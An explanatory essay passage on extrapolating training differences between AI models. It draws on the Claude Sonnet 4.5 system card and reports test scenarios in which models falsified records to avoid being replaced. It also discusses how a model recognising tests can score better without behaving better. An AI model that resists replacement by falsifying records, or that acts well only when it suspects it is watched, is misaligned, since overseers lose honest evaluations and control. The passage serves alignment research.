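The objection is weaker against the general claim that extrapolation amplifies side effects. Nobody planted the bad behaviour in OLMo, and Evon's loss came from an attempt to make a 32-billion-parameter model more helpful. Anthropic also applied the Goodfire method to a large commercial model. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier training checkpoint and with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.

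Amplification made the model blunter. It sometimes began replies to mistaken users by offering "a reality check". Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy and warns that extrapolating such training too far could make a model rude.

The other main effect, which matters more for judging alignment, is that amplification led to more frequent remarks that a scenario looked like a test, often earlier in the answer. Sonnet 4.5 was already more likely than its predecessor to produce such remarks. Anthropic tested the models on scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour, such as falsifying records to avoid being replaced.

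On 100 of these scenarios, Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 never did. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to tests in Sonnet 4.5, its misbehaviour rose to as much as 8% or 9%, depending on the signal. Suppressing random signals of the same strength had no such effect. Someone who saw only the original scores might therefore extrapolate the difference between the models as a direction towards better values, when part of it may be Sonnet 4.5 recognising tests. Anthropic still concludes that Sonnet 4.5 improved in ways that don't depend on recognising tests, since it never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 in these experiments.

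Part of the measured improvement seems to come from the model recognizing that it is being tested. An extrapolated model could recognize tests even more often, and so score better on alignment without behaving any better when it believes a situation is real.
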